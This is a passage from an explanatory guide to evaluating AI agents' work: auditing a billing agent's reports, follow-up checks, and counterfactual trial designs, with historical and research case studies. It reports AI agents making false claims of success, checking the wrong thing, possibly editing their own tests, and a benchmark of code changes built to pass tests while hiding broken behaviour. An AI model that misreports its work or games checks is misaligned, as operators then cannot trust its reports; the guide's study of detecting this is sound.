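With the check, false final claims fell by 27.8 percentage points (95% interval 18.1 to 37.5), or 40 fewer false claims in 144 runs. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but there was no reduction for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could use the check, but it already reported cautiously enough to avoid the false claims the check would have prevented.

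Such caution keeps false reports out of the log, but the operator may still not know whether the customer has the money. Wang also introduced the faults deliberately, so the 27.8 points measure the effect of a check when a tool's reply may be false, but not how often tools give false replies in ordinary use.

An agent's self-check is useful, but the operator also needs to check independently, because the agent can check the wrong thing, as the AI Village agents did when they checked their Sent folders.

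### How developers check

Software developers have more experience than most people with handing work to agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Besides checking the finished work, the developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and watched it run.

Reviewing the finished code was difficult, so some developers treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers settle for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Running a test is better than reading the agent's summary, because it shows what the code does. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and if the agent can edit the tests, a pass may be little better evidence than the agent's summary.

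Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, who sought experienced, heavy users. So the study can't show how common these habits are, though less experienced users probably check less well.

### Auditing 400 disputes

The supplier can't easily inspect all 10,000 disputes by hand, so it audits 400.

The supplier first chooses a record that the agent cannot write to, which rules out the case file. It uses its billing ledger. The agent can request a credit, but only the billing system can add entries to the ledger, and nobody can delete them. The ledger also keeps a dated history, which avoids the problem of the missing wrecks. If the agent had a credit posted on Monday and another program had it reversed on Thursday, the ledger shows both entries.

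Once the agent has closed all 10,000 cases, the supplier draws the 400 at random from the full list. Taking the first 400, or only those with complaints, would measure a different group of cases. If an auditor can't find the account for a case, the case stays in the sample and counts as a mismatch, because replacing it with an easier one would raise the score. A supplier that handles several kinds of dispute should also report each kind separately, because a change in the mix can change the overall score, as it could with the French ports. The supplier may need to sample extra cases of rare kinds, and then has to weight the results to get an overall figure.

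For each case, an auditor compares the agent's report with the ledger. The account, the amount and the number of credits must match. If the agent reported that no credit was due, the ledger should show none. Writing these rules down beforehand helps two auditors reach the same verdict.

In the invented audit, 372 of the 400 disputes, or 93%, match the ledger. Another random 400 would give a slightly different figure, so the supplier should report a margin of error. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* cases, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07/400), or 2.5 percentage points. If the supplier drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

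The true share is therefore probably between 90.5% and 95.5%. At those rates, the agent's report does not match what happened to the account in 450 to 950 of the month's 10,000 disputes. Halving the margin would take about four times as many cases. The margin covers only random sampling error, so it does not account for a biased sample or a careless auditor.

The formula also fails when nearly every case passes. Li and colleagues met this problem when they checked whether their simulated users were making up facts. Two language models labelled 19,390 of the users' replies, and two people reviewed a sample of the labels. A "grounded" label meant that a reply contained no consequential invention, and both reviewers agreed with all 60 of the "grounded" labels they saw. The formula would give a margin of zero, although 60 cases can't show that every such label is right. Li and colleagues instead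 used the Wilson interval, which still works when nearly every case passes, and got a range of 94% to 100%. The models labelled 18,106 replies "grounded", so at the low end of the range, more than 1,000 of those replies would contain consequential inventions.

The same review suggests that automated auditors can be unreliable. Of 60 replies that the language models had labelled as invention, one reviewer confirmed 32 and the other 30. If the supplier uses a model to compare reports with the ledger, people should recheck a random sample of both the reports it passes and the reports it fails.

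An audit that starts from the agent's reports will also miss most credits that the agent posted but never reported, especially those on accounts with no dispute. To find them, the supplier has to draw a second random sample from the ledger entries that the agent's requests produced and look for a report that accounts for each one.

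## Check that the result did its job

In 372 of the 400 audited disputes, the billing ledger matches the agent's report, but some of those customers may still have a wrong bill. For example, the agent could have posted the £38.20 credit it reported when the correct credit, based on the meter readings, was £83.20. To find such cases, the supplier has to check that the bill is correct as well as that the credit was posted.

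### The ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt

In March 1943 a committee advising the head of the US Army Air Forces ranked ball bearings second among German targets, after fighter aircraft. Aircraft engines, tanks and machine tools all needed bearings, and about half of Germany's output came from factories around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. The committee hoped that raids there would slow arms factories that had not been bombed. For that to happen, the bombs had to stop the bearing plants, the stoppage had to leave Germany short of bearings, and the shortage had to delay weapons production.

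About 200 B-17 bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943, and 36 did not return. On 14 October, 228 attacked, and 62 did not return. By this time, Rauch explains, damage reports were meant to replace "the old score board idea" of sorties and tonnage, and to help industrial analysts estimate lost production. Photographs of Schweinfurt showed gutted workshops and fallen roofs, and American commanders believed they had put most of the town's production out of action.

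They were partly right. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey went through the industry's own records and found that Schweinfurt's output in September 1943 was 35% of its level before the first raid. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later put the loss after the October raid at 67%. So the bombs did stop much of the work, but Germany found several ways to live with the loss:

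- Most of the machine tools survived. A grinding machine under a collapsed roof often needed only cleaning and repair.
- Arms factories had bearings in stock and used them up while the plants recovered.
- Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing.
- The government gave one official first call on workers and materials, and the industry spread its machines among other towns.
- Sweden and Switzerland sold Germany more bearings.

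Interpreters had tended to miss hidden damage elsewhere, but at Schweinfurt they overestimated the loss of function because the fallen roofs hid machines that still worked.

By the autumn of 1944, production was back to its level before the raids. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production". This verdict concerns finished weapons, so it is compatible with the steep fall in bearings. It also doesn't mean that the raids cost Germany nothing, since the recovery took labour and materials that had other uses. (Total German arms output rose in this period, but it might have risen faster without the bombing.)

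Speer thought the Allies had given up too soon. He believed that if they had attacked all the bearing plants at once and returned every few weeks, German arms production would have been in serious trouble within two months and at a standstill within four. Few people knew the bearing supply better, but the campaign he described never took place, and in October 1943 it could not have, because the bombers had no fighter escort that far into Germany. The Americans lost 27% of their aircraft in the raid on 14 October. At that rate, a force without replacements would have 28% of its aircraft left after four raids. The bombers did not return for four months, and by then much of the industry had moved. Speer may have been right that Germany was vulnerable, but that does not change the Survey's verdict on the raids the Americans actually flew.

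The dates matter as much as the quantities. An assessor who checked bearing output in September 1943 would have reported a loss of 65%, and one who checked in the autumn of 1944 would have reported no loss. Both figures would have been accurate. Planners could have chosen between them only if they had written down beforehand which weapons they wanted to delay, and by when.

### Did the Patriot destroy the warhead?

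During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army tried to stop them with Patriot interceptors. A Patriot explodes near its target and throws out metal pellets, which have to destroy or disable the explosive warhead at the front of the Scud. On television, each explosion looked like a success, even if the pellets had hit only the fuel tank and the warhead was still falling. Iraq's modifications also made many Scuds break up as they came down, so a Patriot could explode among the debris.

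The Patriot's own equipment could be just as misleading. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the evidence for a panel of the American Physical Society. It quotes the Patriot programme's chief engineer, who said that the fuse could detonate the warhead at up to six times the distance required for a kill. At such distances the Patriot had little or no chance of destroying the Scud, but the system "would still record a kill". Crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that the recorders might cause malfunctions.

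Official estimates of the Patriot missile's success rate in the Gulf War fell as people examined them. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Schwarzkopf once put its record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42. The Army put the overall success rate at 96% in March 1991, 69% in May and 59% in April 1992. The 59% combined 70% in Saudi Arabia with 40% in Israel. Patriots engaged about 44 Scuds, 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, so a 59% rate is about 26 successes.

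The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined how the Army had reached an earlier figure of about 70%. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, told Congress that a draft report behind the figure had assumed a Patriot destroyed the warhead unless somebody found warhead damage on the ground, though some units had never looked for any. One engineer made the site visits in Saudi Arabia in a total of 24 days. He always arrived days or weeks after the impact, when the crater and debris were often gone. A photograph said to show a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

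The Army then graded its evidence and had high confidence in about 11 warhead kills, a quarter of the engagements. In September, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported strong evidence of kills in only about 9% of engagements, or four Scuds. Strong evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. For the Army's other seven kills, GAO found weaker evidence, such as computer data showing that a Patriot had come close.

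The four proven kills put Patriot's success rate at 9% or higher, since the 40 engagements without proof could include any number of further kills. GAO's subtitle begins "Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed". Counting missing fragments as a failure would repeat the Army's mistake of counting a missing crater as a success, because both treat missing evidence as proof. Showing that a Patriot failed takes separate evidence, such as a warhead exploding on the ground.

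Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looked for that evidence in television footage. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, used footage shot at 30 frames a second. At high altitude a Scud moved about 70 metres between frames, and a Patriot could have exploded at any moment in that interval. So they counted a clear miss only if the first frame with an explosion showed the Scud at least three frames' travel away from it. If the Scud appears to travel a distance *d* between frames, and is *N* × *d* from the explosion in that first frame, the true miss distance is at least (*N* − 1) × *d*. With *N* = 3 and *d* = 70 metres, the Patriot missed by at least 140 metres, and it could kill only within 5 to 10 metres.

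Of 32 interception attempts, 24 were clear misses by this test. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, but that does not show whether the warhead survived. Lewis and Postol also used later footage and reports of ground damage to score 29 engagements. They found no sign of a destroyed warhead in any of them and scored 28 as failures. In the remaining engagement, the Scud may have landed outside the area the Patriots were defending.

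GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that several experts rejected the method. They said the footage couldn't show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed, because the images had no depth, the frame rate was too low, and broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. GAO did no technical review of the videos itself. The physicist Peter Zimmerman argued that a flash on the ground could come from burning fuel or a dud landing at high speed, not just from a live warhead. A later reply, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, objected that the criteria for success "virtually guarantee" a score of total failure.

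Sullivan and colleagues found most of the technical objections weak. A slow camera can't measure a miss of 10 metres, but it can show that an interceptor missed by more than 100 metres. They concluded that the Army should have used the videos. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

If all 28 engagements were correctly judged failures, at most 16 of the 44 (36%) can have succeeded, well below the Army's 59%. But only 19 of the 28 judgments are based on a ground flash or extensive ground damage. If only those 19 count as failures, up to 25 engagements (57%) could have succeeded. The Army also counted a warhead as stopped if a Patriot knocked it off course and out of the defended area, even if it then exploded. The videos make the 96% figure untenable and the 59% figure doubtful, but they don't provide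 a reliable success rate.

### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests are usually the first check on a software agent's work. They run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. Outside the laboratory, a person often judges the work too. In open-source projects, for example, contributors submit each change as a "pull request", and maintainers decide whether to merge it.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written them. The pull requests addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026).

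That figure already allows for inconsistent reviewing. METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average. But with only 47 changes, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and METR's intervals don't include that uncertainty.

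A rejection also doesn't always mean that the code didn't work. Some rejected changes left the problem unsolved or broke something else, while others solved it in a style that the project doesn't accept. Whether the second kind did its job depends on whether the job was to fix a fault or to write code that other people can maintain. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors can usually revise their code after a review. METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't have done better. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

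A more recent test builds the maintainers' standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. A solution gets zero if it fails any requirement that the maintainer considers essential, and otherwise earns points for quality. At the launch in June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. A solution that a maintainer would merge can still lose points, so these scores are not acceptance rates. In one example, Opus 4.8 failed a requirement about how the code was written, which made no difference to the program's output. Cognition also sells a competing product and deliberately chose hard tasks.

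Tests can also miss changes in what the software does. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark called AgentMonBench. One part, SilentSwap, contains 500 deliberate changes to working software, five in each of 100 tasks. Each change breaks behavior described in the software's documentation, but the existing tests still pass. The team confirmed each break with a new test that the original version passed and the altered version failed. For example, a program that should give credit only for exact answers is changed to also accept answers with a similar meaning, so its scores look normal but no longer mean what the documentation says.

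Sun and colleagues then gave eight AI models the documentation and the altered code, to see whether they could find the changes. The models scored between 0.13 and 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1, for explaining what had changed. A tool that organised the evidence for them raised the top score to 0.73. Neither passing every test nor a review by another model is therefore enough to establish that code still behaves as documented. Because the team designed the changes to pass the tests, the results don't show how often agents make such changes in ordinary work.

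Stronger tests catch more bad work, but they can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the changes that had passed the old ones (2,184 of 11,041). Before that count, the project's team had found tests in 53 of the 500 tasks that depended on details of one reference solution, so they could reject a correct solution written differently. The team revised or removed them. Anyone who tightens a check should try it on cases known to be good as well as cases known to be bad.

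### How long to wait and what to look for

A maintainer can still judge a change only by what is known at the time. A fault may appear only after people have used the code for a while, so researchers have begun to follow agents' changes after the merge.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for repairs within 30 days. It first used a loose sign of trouble, a later fix to any of the same files, and found one after 22.9% of 4,505 merged agent changes. The figure dropped to 4.5% after people and an AI judge checked whether each fix repaired something the original change had introduced. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for humans' (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

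The strict sign is better than the loose one because busy files get fixed for many reasons. But 4.5% is probably too low, because the search left out repairs made in other files or after day 30. Half of the repairs it found came in the first week, but this doesn't show that most repairs come early, since the search stopped at day 30.

Other studies count any change to the agent's code, which is a weaker sign because people also change code that works well, for instance to add a feature. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that people and agents did not modify agents' lines sooner than human-written lines in the same projects, and modified them later when each pull request counted equally. This doesn't contradict the higher repair rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, because code can need few changes overall and still need more repairs.

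*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, examines how much such results depend on the method. It notes that earlier studies followed code for anywhere from three days to a year, and it reanalyses the group's own data in 88 ways. The direction of the result hardly changed for agents working under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, but for Devin, which works alone, it depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner when they treated every line as independent, but only three did after allowing for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

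If a programmer rewrites a file and changes 500 of an agent's lines in an afternoon, that is one event, and counting it as 500 makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. The supplier could make the same mistake if one wrong tariff spoiled 30 of its 400 audited bills. Its random sample would still give a fair estimate for the month, but the supplier would know much less about next month, when the tariff might be right.

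The supplier can base its initial follow-up period on how its failures are discovered, as it did when it allowed 60 days for two more bills. It can then test that period by following one early batch for six months and recording the day each problem appears. If many appear after day 60, the period is too short. But if the period is very long, more of the later problems will have nothing to do with the agent, because customers move house and prices change.

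The supplier also needs to follow every case for the full period. If it checked all its cases on the same day, those closed on the 30th would have had four weeks less time to go wrong than those closed on the 2nd. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues handled this by dropping changes they could not follow for the full 30 days.

No single sign catches every failure:

| Sign | What it can reveal | Where it can mislead |
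|---|---|---|
| Reopened case or new dispute | The customer still thinks the bill is wrong | Some customers give up, and others write about something new |
| Reversal | Somebody took back the agent's credit | Nobody reverses an error that nobody has noticed, and the reversal may itself be a mistake |
| Repair | Staff had to correct the account by hand | Staff see only some accounts, and routine maintenance can look like a repair |
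| Fresh calculation of the bill | The amount is wrong, even if nobody complained | A faulty meter gives a wrong answer both times |

Reversals and repairs are worth recording even when the final bill is correct. If a staff member notices the agent's mistake on day 20 and fixes it, the bill will be correct when it is checked on day 60, even though the agent didn't settle the dispute.

### The 400 disputes after 60 days

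The supplier rechecks each of its 400 audited disputes 60 days after the agent closed it. It recalculates the bill from the meter readings and searches its phone, email and complaint records for new disputes. In 310 cases (77.5%), the bill is correct and the customer has raised no new dispute. Staff did not have to repair any of these 310 cases.

| Outcome | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Correct bill and no new dispute | 310 |
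| Ledger did not match the agent's report | 28 |
| Ledger matched, but the bill is wrong | 36 |
| Ledger matched and the bill is correct, but the customer raised a new dispute | 17 |
| Ledger matched, but no meter reading is available to check the bill | 9 |

The state check had found only the 28 mismatches. Another 53 disputes passed that check and still failed.

The margin of error, calculated with the same formula as in the state check, is 4.1 percentage points, so the true share for the month is probably between 73.4% and 81.6%. That whole range is below the 85% pass mark the supplier had set. The nine disputes without a reading count as neither successes nor failures. Even if all nine bills turned out to be correct, with no new dispute, the share would rise only to 79.8%, and the top of its range, 83.7%, would still be below the pass mark.

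Dividing 310 by the 372 disputes that passed the state check gives 83%, but this measures only how often a correctly reported action did its job. It leaves out the other 28 customers, whose disputes the agent also told the supplier it had resolved.

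## Estimate what would have happened without the agent

After 60 days, 310 of the supplier's 400 audited disputes (77.5%) were still resolved. The supplier can't credit the agent with all 310, because some would have reached the same outcome without it.

Each dispute has two possible outcomes, Y(1) if the agent handles it and Y(0) if the staff do. Each outcome equals 1 for a lasting resolution and 0 for anything else. The *causal effect* of the agent on that dispute is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if only the agent would have resolved the dispute, −1 if only the staff would have, and 0 if both or neither would have. Nobody can observe this effect, because each dispute goes to either the agent or the staff, so only one of the two outcomes happens.

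The average effect over many disputes is easier to estimate. If chance alone decides who handles each one, the two groups will differ only by luck in the size of the errors, the patience of the customers and everything else. The staff's success rate then estimates what the agent's cases would have achieved with the staff, so:

average effect ≈ mean outcome of the agent's cases − mean outcome of the staff's cases

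Without random assignment, evaluators have to argue for an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had not been used. Historians have made such arguments for decades about the bombing of Germany.

### German arms output under bombing

Albert Speer took over German armaments in February 1942. Arms output was 2.3 times as high by February 1944 and 3.3 times as high by that July, although British and American bombing had grown much heavier. Many people took the rise as proof that bombing had failed. The historian Robert Ehlers writes that until the 1990s almost everyone regarded Bomber Command's campaign as a costly failure. Mark Cartwright, in *Battle of the Ruhr*, calls the 1943 raids on Germany's industrial centre a draw because production "recovered and even increased".

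But output can rise and still be lower than it would have been. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey could measure the fall in ball-bearing production from the industry's records, but there was no record of what Germany would have produced without the bombing. The Survey estimated that raids on cities reduced German production by about 9% in 1943 and 17% in 1944. According to the historian Richard Overy, Speer's officials calculated in January 1945 that, because of bombing, Germany had built 35% fewer tanks, 31% fewer aircraft and 42% fewer lorries in 1944 than planned.

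The officials' figures are higher partly because they used the plan as the counterfactual, and a plan can be unrealistic. Adam Tooze's history of the Nazi economy, *The Wages of Destruction*, describes an Air Ministry draft from autumn 1943 that called for 5,390 aircraft a month by July 1944. Speer's experts said this was unachievable. Monthly output reached 3,538 in September 1944, 34% below the target. If the experts were right, much of that gap would have existed without any bombing. The officials also had an obvious reason to blame the bombers for missed targets.

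Tooze argues that bombing did great damage well before 1944. The rest of German industry depended on the Ruhr's coal and steel, and Bomber Command attacked the region from March 1943. HistoryNet's summary of his argument puts the resulting steel shortfall at 400,000 tons a month. Arms output had been growing, but Tooze finds no sustained increase between July 1943 and February 1944. In an interview with Laurence Rees, he says that Speer's ministry expected the raids to cripple the economy that winter, and that they didn't because the RAF switched to bombing Berlin.

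The size of the loss depends on how output would have grown otherwise. Suppose the index had already reached about 230 in July 1943. The table continues it from there in three ways.

| Arms output (February 1942 = 100) | February 1944 | July 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 230 | 330 |
| No growth after July 1943, even without bombing | 230 | 230 |
| Same number of points added each month as before | 284 | 322 |
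| Same percentage growth each month as before | 324 | 414 |

The three paths give estimated losses of zero, 19% and 29% for February 1944. By July, actual output is well above the first path, slightly above the second and 20% below the third. So the choice of path determines whether bombing seems to have reduced output at all.

The slowdown that Tooze attributes to bombing may have had other causes. Germany was also defeated at Kursk in July 1943, Mussolini fell the same month, and Speer may already have made the easiest improvements. Some historians even think the raids raised output, because they helped Speer persuade Hitler to mobilise the economy more fully. Tooze himself says that the crisis of 1943 pushed Speer into an alliance with Heinrich Himmler, whose SS supplied slave labour from the concentration camps. If so, bombing destroyed some production but indirectly led to more, with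 terrible human suffering.

The late surge isn't conclusive evidence either. About two-thirds of it came from aircraft. Even a simple fighter took six months to build, so workers and materials that the Air Ministry had obtained in 1943 must have produced much of the increase.

Comparing bombed factories with unbombed ones wouldn't avoid these arguments, because Speer moved resources between them. In June 1944 he told journalists that his ministry had been shifting capacity from tanks to aircraft since February. Suppose two factories each make 100 engines a month, and bombing cuts the first one's output by 40. The ministry then moves machines and workers from the second factory to the first until each makes 80. Comparing the two would now show no effect, although Germany has lost 40 engines a month. Other countries wouldn't work as a comparison group either, because none had Germany's economy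 and fought Germany's war without being bombed.

### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

Researchers can assign AI tools at random, which they can't do with bombing. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested whether such tools made programmers faster. The 16 developers in the study had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

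They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they could also choose to work without it. The outcome was the percentage change in the time a task took:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

| | Change in time | What a 60-minute task would take |
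|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Outside experts predicted the effect less accurately than the developers did. Economists expected a time saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers expected 38%.

The developers forecast how long tasks would take fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Staff have to do the same when an operator asks how much time an agent saves them.

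The simple ratio of average times gave a slowdown of 34%. Judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed were by chance slightly harder, and correcting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%. The correction is fair because the developers made those forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not have influenced them.

The result applies to developers using early-2025 tools on large, mature projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues found signs that the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown, and they warned against applying the figure to other settings or later models. The developers also reported their own times, and they knew whether they had used AI.

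### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports an 18% reduction in time for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and a 4% reduction for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable.

By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of it because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

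In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of her total time. If she submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the estimated saving will be zero even if the trial is run perfectly. Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but it doesn't account for the tasks she left out.

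Other problems arose after the tasks were randomly assigned. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. Some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Possible remedies include higher pay, shorter and more intensive trials, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task would stop them from selecting tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

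The supplier could damage its own comparison in a similar way. If a manager takes urgent disputes back from the staff and gives them to the agent, the 1,000 held-out cases will no longer resemble the others. The supplier should make the draw only after a dispute has arrived, and count each case in its assigned group, whoever handles it.

### Three designs

An operator who can't randomise, or who has already given everyone the agent, has to estimate the counterfactual another way. The table compares a holdout group with two common alternatives.

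| Design | Source of the counterfactual | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | Cases that chance kept from the agent | The draw is random, cases stay in their groups, and neither group affects the other | People refuse, swap groups or drop out |
| Staggered rollout | Teams that get the agent later or never | Without the agent, all teams would have changed by the same amount | The first teams were already improving faster |
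| Before-and-after with a comparison series | The adopters' earlier record, adjusted using people who never got the agent | The two series would have kept moving together | Something else happens to the adopters at the same time |

Even with a good holdout group, the result depends on the outcome measured. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned customers to a new support agent or an older bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The agent raised the share of conversations closed without a human from 63.3% to 80.8%, and lowered the share of customers who came back within 48 hours from 34.1% to 28.9%. The drop in returning customers is better evidence that the agent helped than the rise in closed conversations, though 48 hours is too short to catch an error that reappears on the next month's bill.

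The result also depends on the alternative. In a trial of a sales agent on 100 websites, Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, found that it raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% interval 5.1 to 14.9) compared with having no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with human sales staff instead. Of the people who started a chat, 11.26% bought or enquired seriously with the agent and 11.20% with the staff. So the agent was worth having if the alternative was nothing, but it sold about as well as a person. (It cost far less, at 6 cents a conversation instead of $3.40.)

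The comparison with staff is the weaker of the two. 5.8% of visitors opened a chat with a person and 8.1% opened one with the agent, so the two sets of people who chatted may have differed from each other. The 10.0% figure avoids this problem because it counts everyone in each group, including those who never opened a chat. But Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the agent, no outside statistician has confirmed the results, and the trial was not publicly registered.

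The usual calculation for a staggered rollout is a *difference in differences*, the change among teams that got the agent minus the change over the same period among teams that didn't. Suppose the supplier had started its agent in the north only. If lasting resolutions rose from 66% to 76% in the north and from 68% to 71% in the south, the estimated effect would be 10 − 3 = 7 points. The south's initial lead doesn't matter, but the estimate is wrong if the north would have improved faster than the south without the agent.

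*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used this design at a software company whose developers took up AI tools at different times. Even before they had the tools, early adopters submitted nearly two standard deviations more code changes than their colleagues. A direct comparison of users and non-users would have included that gap in the estimated effect of AI. The study instead compared each developer with their own earlier months and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to remove the general trend. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. However, the developers chose when to start, so the estimate would be too high if some adopted AI at the beginning of a busy project.

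The third design suits a launch that reaches many people at once. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who used a coding agent in the week of 5 January 2026. They used 15 months of earlier data to model how the adopters' output, counted in merged code changes, moved with that of engineers who never used an agent. They then used the non-users' output to predict what the adopters would have produced without the agents. The adopters' actual output was 24.0% higher than predicted (95% interval 14.5 to 33.7).

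This method removes the effects of holidays, company-wide deadlines and anything else common to both groups. It can't remove the effect of an event that involves only the adopters, such as a product launch in their division. To look for such problems, Murphy-Hill and colleagues pretended that the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, when there should have been no effect. They estimated an effect of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. This is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough to allow a bias of several points, and the test can't detect an event that coincided with the real rollout in January.

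Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 50.1% more changes in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. This probably overstates the agent's effect, because someone who spends the whole week coding has more changes to merge and more occasions to use the agent. The researchers treat the figure as an association. All three work for Microsoft, which sells such tools. The number of merged changes is also a measure of output, which may have little to do with the value of the work.

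### When one group affects the other

All three designs can fail if the agent changes results in the comparison group. Economists call this *spillover*, and it happened when Speer moved machines between factories. In Tannenbaum's trial, visitors in different groups booked from the same stock of hotel rooms. If the agent sells the last room to one visitor, a visitor in the group without an agent can't book it. One group then gains a sale and the other loses one, although the hotel would have filled the room anyway. Tannenbaum recorded the dates when hotels sold out so that the analysis could be repeated without those dates.

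In software development, the agent's extra output can create work for other people. In a study by He and colleagues, the number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled. If developers without AI spend more time reviewing changes written with it, they will write less code, and the gap in output between them and the AI users will widen even if the AI users produce no more than before.

Spillover can also help the comparison group. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 647 customer-service workers on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. A randomly chosen 302 of them supervised an agent that handled simple chats, while they still handled the harder ones themselves. Simple chats became 16.8% shorter, with no significant change in how many customers came back about the same problem within a week. But customers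 rated these chats 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale.

Ratings rose by 0.091 points on the harder chats, which the agent never handled, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. Wang and colleagues could measure this because they randomised workers instead of chats. If they had randomly assigned individual chats to the agent or to a person on the same team, the agent would probably have improved the human chats too, so the comparison would have understated the agent's benefit.

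The best remedy is usually to randomise larger units, such as whole teams, offices or towns, so that most of the spillover stays inside one group. This makes the estimate less precise, because 1,000 disputes from ten towns may share a few causes, such as one batch of faulty meters.

### From 10,000 successes to 750

The supplier has a holdout group, so its calculation is short. After 60 days, it uses the same method to check the agent's 400 disputes and the 1,000 that went to the staff. In both groups, a bill it can't check doesn't count as resolved. Ideally, the people checking don't know who handled each case.

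| | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes checked | 400 | 1,000 |
| Lastingly resolved | 310 | 700 |
| Share | 77.5% | 70.0% |

The estimated effect is 77.5 − 70.0 = 7.5 percentage points. Both shares come from samples, so the margin of error has to include the uncertainty in each:

1.96 × √(0.775 × 0.225/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/1,000) ≈ 0.050, or 5 points

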